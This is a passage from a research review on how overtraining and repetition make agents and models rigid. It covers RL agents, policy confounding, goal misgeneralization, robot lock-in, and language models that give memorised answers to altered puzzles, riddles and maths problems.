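In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) simulated a rat overtraining experiment. Their agents chose between pressing a lever, which half the time earned a reward of 1, and "leisure", which always earned 0.1. Different agents trained for between 100 and 2,000 trials. In the next 750 trials, pressing the lever no longer earned anything. The longer the agents had trained, the more they persisted in pressing.

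Each agent had two neural networks. A control network chose the actions, while a default network learned to imitate it. Noise in the default network's connections kept its policy simple, and training penalised the control network for departing from that policy. After a short first phase, the default network had barely learned to press the lever, so the control network could stop pressing with little penalty. After a long first phase, the default network strongly favoured pressing, so the penalty discouraged the control network from stopping.

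Removing the default network weakened the effect of long training. The p(1 − p) factor could explain some of the remaining effect, but Moskovitz and colleagues did not test the two causes separately. They also built the penalty into the agent, so the simulation shows that this design can produce inflexibility after overtraining, but not whether rats or people work the same way.

The penalty helps when practice is varied. In another simulation, Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to reach goals scattered across a small grid of rooms, then moved the goals to squares that had never held one. Agents with a simple default network found the shortest route to a new goal sooner than agents whose default network had no limit on its complexity. The simple default had presumably stored behaviour useful for reaching any goal, such as how to get through the doorways. In the agents that practised a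 single action, stored behaviour had made adapting harder.

A third simulation is much closer to Norman's missed turn-off. For 30,000 episodes, a cue indicated which of two corners the agent should go to, and one corner was cued nine times as often as the other. The trained agent still went to the rare corner when the cue called for it. When the researchers disabled the control network, the agent headed for the usual corner regardless of the cue. As with the driver, practice determined where the agent went without control but did not cause the loss of control.

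### How location replaces a remembered signal

The lever-pressing agents continued to learn after the change. A policy can also fail when only the agent's path through the task has changed. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization. They give the example of a robot that fetches coffee along a corridor and makes copies in a printer room. The robot has often been in the printer room, but never on the way to get coffee. When someone blocks the corridor, it goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy.

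The experiments used a small simulated maze, the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel right to the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 point for reaching that goal and loses 1 point for reaching the other. It also loses 0.1 points with every step, so it should take a direct route. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so it can still use the signal at the end.

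At first the agent needs the signal to choose the right goal, because it wanders and could have reached any square after either colour. As it improves, it may settle on the upper route after green and the lower route after purple. From then on, its location reveals which signal it saw. An agent on the upper route can always go to the green goal, so the network can drop the signal from its calculation with no loss of reward.

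The agent's own behaviour has created the correlation between location and colour. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. They define it by comparing two predictions. If we watch a trained agent arrive at the green goal, we can predict a reward of 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If we place the agent there ourselves, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal. The policy has confounded the agent's picture of its situation if these predictions differ.

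To test the trained agents, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent on the upper route slip to the lower one and vice versa. This breaks the link between location and signal, so an agent that relies on location heads for the wrong goal. The agent still ends up somewhere familiar, since it could have moved between the routes in the original maze too.

Suau and colleagues tested agents repeatedly during training in both the original maze and the icy one. They trained some with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that learns only from steps the current policy has just taken. These agents' scores at first rose in both mazes. As the agents settled on their preferred routes, their scores fell in the icy maze but remained good in the original, so the decline did not show in the training score.

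The researchers also measured whether the policy was using the signal. They switched the signal from green to purple in the agent's stored observations and recorded how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the upper right of the maze, where the agent has to commit to a goal. This effect was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000. The signal still mattered at the starting square, where it determined the agent's route.

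So these agents learned to use the signal at the end of the maze, then stopped using it there after further training. Of the experiments with simulated agents, this one comes closest to showing that practice itself creates a routine that misfires. Unlike Hardwick's volunteers, the agents would not do better with more time to respond, because their policies no longer connect the signal with the choice of goal.

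Two other mazes produced the same rise and fall. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. After enough successful runs, the agent is near the door only when it has the key. If researchers then start it near the door without the key, it goes straight for the door. In Diversion, the agent fails even though it can see everything it needs, including which of two rows it is in, so the failure does not require forgetting. Its usual path never leaves the top row, so it learns to ignore the row and goes wrong when a diversion sends it to the bottom.

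Other researchers had found particular cases of this earlier. Suau and colleagues cite a 2018 review in which Machado and colleagues pointed out that an agent could score well on the standard set of Atari video games by memorising a sequence of button presses, because the games always unfolded the same way. In 2020, Song and colleagues found agents that used background clouds or the game's timer to choose their next move. The timer works perfectly as a cue as long as the agent reaches each place at the same moment every time.

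### Old experience, random actions and the advantage function

Agents trained with another common algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), kept performing as well as possible in all three altered mazes long after they had mastered the original task. DQN learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. It trains on a replay buffer, a store of past steps that includes those taken by earlier versions of the policy. An agent that now always takes the upper route after green can therefore still learn from times when it took the lower one.

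DQN agents did well when the buffer held the latest 100,000 steps, but when it held only 10,000 they declined in the icy maze much as the PPO agents had. By design, these agents took their last random actions at around step 20,000. By step 30,000, the small buffer would have held nothing from exploration, while the large one would have kept some of it until about step 120,000. If training continued for long enough, a large buffer might therefore only postpone the problem.

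Continued exploration also helped. When Suau and colleagues had DQN agents keep choosing 10 per cent of their actions at random, the agents maintained their performance in the icy maze even with the small buffer. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO agents' chosen actions with random ones also stopped their performance there from declining. In both cases, the agents still trained on many successful repetitions, but they also kept straying from their usual routes, so location no longer perfectly predicted the signal.

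Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door. An agent that starts near the key and mostly moves correctly will hardly ever reach the door without the key, even if some of its moves are random. An agent can learn about an exception from random actions only if they lead to it often enough.

In a later paper, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) traced much of the difference to how the algorithm weights each experience. It can use the action's value, Q, which is the total reward that follows the action, or its advantage, Q − V, where V is the average reward the agent can expect in what the network represents as the same situation. With advantage weighting, a success counts for a lot if it was surprising and for very little if the agent nearly always succeeds in that situation.

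Suau calculated both for an agent in the last square before the door, assuming its policy depends only on location. Moving right always has a value of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| How often the agent takes the best action | How often it lacks the key in the last square | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
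| 70% | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses values, every success strengthens the move by the same amount, and a failure without the key doesn't weaken it. If training uses advantages, another success hardly strengthens the move once the agent succeeds reliably, but a rare failure weakens it substantially.

The two methods would give the same average update with unlimited data, so the difference between them comes from learning in small batches. A small batch may contain twenty successes with the key but no failures without it. As expected, larger batches helped agents trained on values in Key2Door and Diversion, but they made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

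In all three mazes, agents trained on advantages performed well in both the original and the altered versions, while those trained on values failed in the altered ones. In the Frozen T-Maze, the successful agents were still using the signal throughout the maze after 100,000 steps. They also kept taking different, equally short routes instead of settling on one for each colour.

PPO normally uses advantages, so its failures in the 2023 experiments were puzzling. Suau suggested that they were caused by a common extra step, which rescales the advantages in every batch to a standard size. This makes small advantages larger and removes most of the protection. When he compared PPO with and without the rescaling, agents trained with it again did badly in the altered version of Key2Door. The same number of repetitions can therefore produce a brittle policy or a robust one, depending on whether the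 advantages are rescaled.

### More steps or more varied levels

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's habits determine what it experiences later. In many other training set-ups, researchers choose the situations, so the agent keeps meeting exceptions however settled its behaviour becomes. Research on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, mostly uses this second kind of set-up.

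In a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The same year, Shah and colleagues described an agent that collected apples and also picked up shields for protection against monsters. Its training episodes were short, so monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Both agents had trained extensively, but more of the same training would have given them little incentive to change.

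According to Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Langosco and colleagues found that the failure did not occur if the coin lay away from its usual place in 2 per cent of training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then asked how rare such informative levels can be before an agent may learn the wrong goal.

Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each level, and informative levels make up a fraction α of training. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each informative level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training never reaches a perfect score. If it stops within a small distance ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal may look fully trained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such a policy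 can exist, but not that training will find it. Whether it does also depends on which goal the network learns more easily.

The argument implies that longer training should help, because it brings the agent closer to the best possible score. This shrinks ε, so even a small loss in rare levels becomes worth eliminating. In the Frozen T-Maze, long training had the opposite effect because the agent had stopped visiting the places where it could lose reward.

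Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes where a mouse searches for cheese. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as going to the cheese. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels for 200 million steps learned to go to the cheese rather than the corner only when about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. In a second maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in about 1 per cent of levels was enough.

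They then extended training in the maze with the dish. When 0.1 per cent of levels were informative, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after the first 200 million steps. With even rarer informative levels, further training helped less and less, and 1.5 billion steps did not solve the problem. If each run of 128 steps used a new level, an agent would meet about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. About 1,600 of these would be informative at a rate of 0.1 per cent, but only about 16 at 0.001 per cent. Extending training to 1.5 billion steps would raise the 16 to about 117.

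The researchers made rare levels more useful by changing how often the agent practised them. Their method uses regret, the gap between what the agent earned in a level and what the best policy would have earned. The method is called minimax regret because training aims to minimise the largest regret that any choice of levels could produce. If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the training program selects more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within ε of the best result by this standard will also score within ε of the best possible on any later mix of the same levels, however rare the informative ones were at the start.

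The practical versions work less well because the program has to find informative levels and estimate regret. In the corner maze, all of them produced the intended behaviour when 1 per cent of levels were informative, whereas random selection needed about 10 per cent. Most also did better with the dish in 200 million steps than random selection did in 1.5 billion. But in a harder task with keys and chests, one version estimated regret so poorly that it did worse than random selection. Choosing what to practise is usually better than practising longer, but only if the program can identify where the agent is weak.

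The network received the dish's position through six input channels and the cheese's through one. When the researchers reduced the dish to one channel, randomly chosen agents from either kind of training mostly learned the intended goal, even when informative levels were rare. The goal an agent learns from practice with the same mazes can therefore also depend on which object the network detects more easily.

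### What an earlier stage of training leaves behind

A routine can also come from an earlier task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a black diamond. They then trained copies of each agent to find a different object, such as a red cross. Afterwards, they put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

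After the second stage, agents still favoured colours and shapes that had earned reward only in the first. If the two targets shared a feature, such as their shape, agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about the second target's new features. The agents resembled the accountants who applied old tax rules more readily than newcomers did, although the mazes did not penalise agents for their old preferences.

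Brown and Young fixed each stage at 3 million steps, so they did not test whether a longer first stage leaves a stronger preference. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of targets. The order of the stages seems to have had a fairly small effect overall, because a model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it.

Their model represents learning with the same p(1 − p) factor as before, multiplied by another factor that falls to zero when the value of the target reaches a fixed ceiling. In the model, a longer first stage would therefore strengthen the old preference until the value reached that ceiling, and further training would change nothing. Training copies of the same agent for 1, 3 and 10 million steps in the first stage would show whether real networks behave this way.

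### Robots that follow the familiar scene

Robots provide some evidence from outside small mazes. Several recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train such a model on a large, varied dataset, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of a specific job. The robots in the following studies learned the job by imitating demonstrations, without rewards, so the slow unlearning by trial and error described above does not directly apply to them.

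Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, fine-tuned a robot model on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task and then changed only the instruction. After training to put a blue block on a green one, the model was told to put the green block on the blue one. With standard fine-tuning, it still put the blue block on the green one, which Huang and colleagues call lock-in. Ignorance probably does not explain the error, because the model's earlier, broader training had covered the objects and the robot already had the necessary skill.

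In another task, all the demonstrations showed the robot putting the right-hand cup in a box. When the instruction named the left-hand cup, a model fine-tuned with an earlier remedy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. A model trained on far more demonstrations succeeded in 11. But after learning to open a door labelled with a banana, that model failed all 20 attempts to open one labelled with an apple, so more data did not reliably prevent the problem.

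Their own remedy, DeLock, succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the cup and 13 of 20 with the door. It limits how far the image-processing part of the network can change during fine-tuning. When the robot acts, the model calculates one movement for the practised instruction and another for the new one, then exaggerates the difference between them. Without this second step, the robot failed every attempt at both tasks. The fine-tuned model evidently still responded to the instruction, but too weakly to change what the robot did. In this respect it was more like a person who can still override a habit than like the agent in the Frozen T-Maze, which had stopped using the signal at the end.

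Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied a closer counterpart of policy confounding. They trained robot models on two tasks, each of which always came with its own camera angle, background or object colour. A model could therefore select the task from the scene without using the instruction. They then tested the models by pairing each instruction with the other task's scene and counting how often the robot attempted the task that matched the scene.

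When the two camera angles differed most, a model called π0 followed the scene in 99 per cent of these tests. A smaller model, SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, never did so, but it completed the instructed task only 10 per cent of the time. Most of its failures therefore had some cause other than a familiar routine taking over. A researcher who measured only success could not have told the two kinds of failure apart.

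Gerigk and colleagues also tested a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. When only the cup's colour had matched the task in training, a variant of SmolVLA followed the colour in 17.5 per cent of tests where it conflicted with the written instruction. When a towel in the background had also matched the task, the variant followed the scene in every conflicting test. They then added a training step that continually disrupted these visual cues, making the instruction a more reliable guide. The same variant then followed the instruction in every conflicting test, though they trained only one policy for each condition.

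Neither group tested a robot model after different amounts of fine-tuning in a way that could show a rise and fall like the one in the icy maze. The nearest evidence comes from Gerigk and colleagues, who measured during training how strongly the instruction influenced the planned movement compared with the scene. Under ordinary training, this relative influence rose too little, and in some models it fell. Longer training on the same pairs of scene and instruction was therefore unlikely to cure the habit, but they did not establish that it would have made the habit worse.

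The small mazes were designed to bring out policy confounding, and Suau and colleagues left open how often it occurs in realistic settings. Suau also drew no conclusion about whether advantages would protect agents in more complex tasks. A maze with two routes and one signal makes it unusually easy for location to replace the signal completely. A robot in a busy kitchen would seldom take the same path twice, which should give it some of the protection that random actions gave the agents in the maze. The results are more likely to apply to a robot that repeats one job in one place, or to a broadly trained model in the last, narrow stage of its training.

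## 2022 to 2026: language models that give familiar answers to changed problems

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. Textbooks and websites have explained this for decades, so the answer presumably appears many times in the enormous collections of text that language models learn to predict.

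Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave models a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong. Two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants that sheep, not the car. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors, chosen at random from those that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

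Several models answered "switch", but the contestant should stay. In six games, the first door hides the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep and the car twice each, on average. If it hides the valuable sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If it hides the ordinary sheep, he can't reveal it. If it hides the car, he reveals the ordinary sheep half the time. The ordinary sheep therefore appears in three games, and in two of those the first door hides the valuable sheep.

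A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a familiar one took over, even though this error resembles Norman's driver going home without the fish. The model may be bad at this kind of probability problem. If it guessed at random among the three options (switch, stay or no difference), it would say "switch" a third of the time. The error would look much more like capture if the same model solved the same problem without the familiar cues. Three envelopes could hold a red card, a blue card and a blank, with a colour-blind helper in place of the host. Bilalić and colleagues used this kind of control in their chess experiment, where players found the shorter mate once the familiar one was impossible.

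Avena and colleagues did not try such a version. When they disguised other classic problems without changing the answers, scores fell by more than 20 per cent on average, so familiar cues usually help. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original problem, which shows that the cues can be hard to remove completely.

Even a clear case would resemble a slip less than a strong-but-wrong mistake, like that of the family doctor in Reason's example who took meningitis for flu.

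### Altered puzzles and riddles

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with different answers. They report that the 11 models they tested were close to perfect on the originals. OpenAI's o3 solved the most variants, 89 (60 per cent), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 87 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 81. GPT-4o solved 44, and five smaller open models solved between 33 and 74.

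In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each set off in a random direction, and the chance that two of them collide is three quarters. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so they can't collide, but models from all three companies still answered three quarters. The variant's wording may have contributed, because it describes the ants as "randomly" picking the clockwise direction. One model's answer explicitly interpreted this as picking a direction at random.

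Other variants also depend on the reader's assumptions. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. The evaluators marked any other explanation wrong, even a plausible one. In the total scores, wrong answers therefore include familiar answers, other errors and some disagreements about the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried prompting models to read the problem twice and not to use memorised solutions, but this raised the scores of the five open models by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

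Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

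The models averaged 85 per cent on the genuine riddles and 51 per cent on the altered ones, while people scored 51 per cent on the genuine riddles and 81 per cent on the altered ones. Only eight of the 600 human answers came from people who already knew the riddle, and the researchers excluded those. Hardly anyone therefore had a practised answer to overcome, like the people who attempted the water-jar problems without any practice problems. So the result doesn't show that people would be more flexible than the models after the same practice.

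The researchers also measured how well each model remembered the original riddles by giving it the first 40 per cent of each riddle's words and asking it to continue the text exactly.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
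| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

Among eight of the nine models, those that recalled more riddles did worse on the altered ones. The three that recalled 10 per cent or less scored 50 to 57 per cent, while the other five scored 35 to 47. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but did better than the human participants, so a model can recall a riddle well and still answer the altered version correctly. None of the models used a thinking mode, which has a model reason at length before answering, and some might have done much better with one.

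Comparing riddles is more informative than comparing models, because models differ in many ways besides memory. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 43 per cent higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24 per cent lower. If recall roughly reflects how often a riddle appeared in training, this is what we would expect if practice made the old answer intrude. However, the comparison is observational, and the tricks in famous riddles may be harder to remove cleanly.

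Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 91 per cent involved a trick where there was none. Some of these used a new trick instead of repeating the old solution. Some of the errors may therefore come from a general habit of giving trick answers to riddles, which a model could learn without having seen that particular riddle. To separate this habit from the effect of repeated training on a particular riddle, researchers could write new riddles, train copies of one model on each of them once, ten times or a hundred times, and test every copy on the altered versions.

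### Preferences that memory does not explain

A model can also favour one answer for reasons unrelated to its training on that problem. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) took logic puzzles in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, and removed clues until each puzzle had two, three or four valid solutions, including the original one. A model that had memorised the original solution could have kept giving it and been correct.

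All six models strongly preferred one solution. Its share of valid answers was 24 to 42 percentage points higher than if they had chosen evenly. The order in which the puzzle listed the possible values largely predicted which solution they preferred. The models tended to answer as if they tried the values in that order and stopped at the first complete solution. Reversing the lists increased the newly predicted solution's share of answers by 30 to 52 points. Some preference remained when the researchers shuffled the presentation, but the original puzzle's solution did not explain it.

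When Hou and Tang added a clue that left only one of the other solutions, the models found it almost as often as they found their preferred solution when the clue pointed to that one instead. This doesn't contradict the riddle results, because a logic-grid puzzle has presumably appeared in training far less often than a famous riddle. But it means we can't assume that a model that keeps giving the same answer is repeating it from memory.

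Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, came closer to Luchins's experiment by putting the practice problems in the prompt. They gave three models sums that had to be worked out in full, then sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which only requires adding 5 and 9. The practice problems did not make the solutions longer. This is weak evidence against an Einstellung effect, because each condition had only six test problems. The experiment also tested the effect of examples in the prompt, not of repeated training.

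### Reasoning models and stated conditions

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of steps before answering, often by rewarding correct final answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that these extra steps often made models less likely to notice that a familiar problem had changed. In contrast, extra time helped Hardwick's volunteers to override old key presses.

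Researchers altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of ten famous puzzles. One variant of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle begins with a permanently infertile pair, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another question included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a model treated as a typing error.

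To exclude failures caused by misreading, the researchers had another language model judge whether the early part of each response reflected the stated conditions, and counted only the responses that passed. Four of the models could answer with thinking mode on or off.

| Model | Altered puzzles, thinking off | Altered puzzles, thinking on | Altered AIME problems, thinking off | Altered AIME problems, thinking on |
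|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% | 46% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% | 59% | 50% |

(The AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.)

Qwen3-235B provides some of the control that the Monty Hall example lacked. Even when all its responses count, it solved 65 per cent of the altered puzzles with thinking off and 38 per cent with thinking on, so many of its failures with thinking on were not due to inability. Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems. When the final answer was wrong, the paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution as the response went on. This is better evidence than the final score that a familiar solution took over.

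The model may sometimes have had good reason to doubt the question, since someone who sends a slightly odd version of a famous puzzle has often miscopied it, and guessing what they meant could be helpful. To test this, the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the conditions as written. Its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent, depending on the wording. This was still far below the 75 per cent it had scored on the original problems without these instructions.

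Cutting the reasoning short helped more with the altered problems. When the researchers made Qwen3-32B answer after 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), its score on the altered AIME problems rose to 54 per cent, but its score on the original problems fell from 75 to 31 per cent. The alterations had made many problems simpler, so long reasoning was less necessary and gave the model more opportunity to return to the original solution. But more reasoning doesn't always strengthen the familiar answer. Another model, o4-mini, did better on both sets of altered mathematics problems at medium or high reasoning effort than at low effort.

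Other tests found that reasoning helped. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But they are different models, and o3 may be better for reasons other than its reasoning. Avena and colleagues tested models on 20 counterintuitive probability problems with reasoning mode on and off, and scores were generally higher with it on. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 84 per cent with reasoning on. Whether reasoning brings back the familiar solution seems to depend on the model and the problem.

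Turning a thinking mode on or off doesn't change the network's weights, so the four pairs in the table compare ways of using a model, not amounts of training. Jang and colleagues made several comparisons between a model and versions of it that developers had trained further. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63 per cent on the altered AIME problems, while five versions with further reinforcement learning scored between 47 and 59 per cent. On altered problems from MATH-500, another standard test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56 per cent and the five versions scored between 37 and 57 per cent.

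These figures suggest that some kinds of reasoning training make models more rigid, but the score leaves out responses that the judge thought had misread the problem, which can change the ranking. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B, solved 38 per cent of all the altered puzzles, against 30 per cent for its predecessor. Among the responses that counted, it solved slightly fewer (39 per cent against 41). The versions also differed in their training problems, rewards and methods, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which part of reinforcement learning causes the rigidity. Their comparisons therefore can't show that more practice alone causes it.

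Hou and Tang followed one model, Olmo 3 7B Think, through successive stages of training. It already favoured one solution after learning from worked examples, and the final stage of reinforcement learning made no clear difference. They tested it on puzzles with several correct answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether later training makes a model ignore a changed condition. But it shows that a model can develop a strong preference for one answer without reinforcement learning.

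### Learning from solutions and learning from results

A model could memorise its training problems either by copying written solutions (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The method might affect how its learning transfers to new versions of those problems.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the same 64 programming problems with each training method. They saved versions of the model during training and compared those that solved about the same share of the original problems. Otherwise, one method could look better just because the model had learned more from it. They then gave each problem a completely new story but kept the required program and its tests the same.

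| Training | Correct on original problems | Correct on recast problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 29% |
| Supervised | 42% | 29% |
| Supervised | 51% | 32% |
| Supervised | 61% | 31% |
| Supervised | 69% | 29% |
| Reinforcement | 41% | 32% |
| Reinforcement | 49% | 34% |
| Reinforcement | 60% | 38% |
| Reinforcement | 71% | 43% |
| Reinforcement | 80% | 49% |

As supervised training continued, the model solved many more of the original problems but hardly any more of the recast ones. Reinforcement learning improved its results on both, and raised its score on unrelated problems from 22 per cent before training to 37 per cent at the last point measured. There was no sign of the rise and fall that policy confounding caused in Suau and colleagues' icy maze.

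After supervised training, the model chose the wrong type of algorithm less often on the original problems, but nearly as often as before on the recast ones. After reinforcement learning, most of the improvement carried over to the recast problems. This suggests that the methods differed because supervised training taught the model to recognise the story more than the underlying task.

However, a recast problem tests whether a model can still find the old solution, so a model that gave the old program every time would get a perfect score. To test for something like capture, Zhang and colleagues would have to keep the story and change what the program must do, so that the model had to avoid the old solution, as it does in an altered riddle.

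They came closer to this when they trained the model on Python solutions and then asked it to solve the original problems in C++. During supervised training, 17.6 per cent of the C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5 per cent during reinforcement learning. The Python solutions may have interfered with writing C++, though a program can fail to compile for other reasons. When the supervised model learned from its own correct solutions instead of the supplied ones, 6.8 per cent of its programs failed to compile, and it did better on recast and unrelated problems. Some of the disadvantage of supervised training therefore came from using supplied solutions rather than from copying in itself.

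### Repeating the same solutions

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) varied how many times a model trained on the same solution, an effect that none of these comparisons shows. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve about 95 per cent of the test problems when it reasoned before answering. Three copies of the model were trained on correct solutions it had written to other mathematics problems. Each copy trained on 4,480 examples in total.

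The drilled copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, while the once-trained copy saw 4,480 solutions once each. The fresh-solution copy practised the drilled copy's 579 problems just as often, but saw a different correct solution almost every time. Comparing it with the drilled copy shows whether any harm comes from repeating the text or from having too few problems.

All three copies still solved about 95 per cent of the test problems after this training. Sheikh then trained them further on material unrelated to mathematics. The mildest version was one pass through a set of everyday instructions. Two harsher versions used only 20 updates but tripled the learning rate, one with everyday instructions and the other with puzzles followed by bare answers.

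| Later training | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh-solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Everyday instructions, one pass | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Everyday instructions, high learning rate | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Puzzles with bare answers, high learning rate | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

Only the drilled copy became worse. The fresh-solution copy had practised the same problems just as often, so the cause was the repeated text. Sheikh also tested earlier checkpoints of the drilled copy, and after one or three passes through the solutions, the harsher training lowered its score by at most about three percentage points. Most of the fragility developed between the third pass and the eighth, while the score before any later training stayed the same. This is overtraining in the usual sense, but an ordinary test would not detect the damage.

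After the harsher training, the drilled copy often stopped reasoning after a few lines or repeated itself, rather than giving old solutions to new problems. The test did not include altered versions of familiar problems. The drilled copy lost its practised reasoning too easily under new training. In one respect, this is the reverse of what happened to Shiffrin and Schneider's participants, whose practised response persisted after it had become useless.

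After the high-rate instruction training, five updates on mathematics solutions closed 98 per cent of the gap between the drilled and once-trained copies. Twenty updates on reasoning examples with almost no mathematics worked equally well. The ability was still there, and the instruction training had mostly disrupted the habit of reasoning through a problem to the end.

Sheikh's explanation for the large losses involves the way these copies learned. The original network stayed fixed, and training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights. For each part of the network that it modifies, the adapter multiplies two matrices, U and V, and adds the product to the original weights. If an update changes them by ΔU and ΔV, the product changes by approximately

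UΔV + ΔUV.

The same update changes the network more when U and V are larger. Drilling left U about twice as large as in the once-trained copy, and later updates moved the drilled copy's weights about 1.6 times as far.

As this account predicts, the drilled copy's score fell less when Sheikh merged the adapter into the network and began the later training with a new one. One pass through the everyday instructions then did no harm. The high-rate instruction training still lowered the score to 86 per cent, compared with 95 for the once-trained copy, so the size of the adapter can't be the whole explanation. Mixing in a small share of the old solutions (about 6 per cent of each batch) also helped. With the original adapter, the drilled copy then scored 91.5 per cent after the high-rate instruction training, instead of 59.3.

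The drilled copy was more fragile in every repetition of the mathematics experiment, but its extra loss after high-rate instruction training ranged from 13 to 61 percentage points. The result also depends on the model already having the skill. When Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do before, the drilled copy learned less, solving 38 per cent of new problems compared with 66 per cent for the once-trained copy. The fresh-solution copy then lost the most after gentler instruction training, while high-rate training eliminated the new skill in all three copies.
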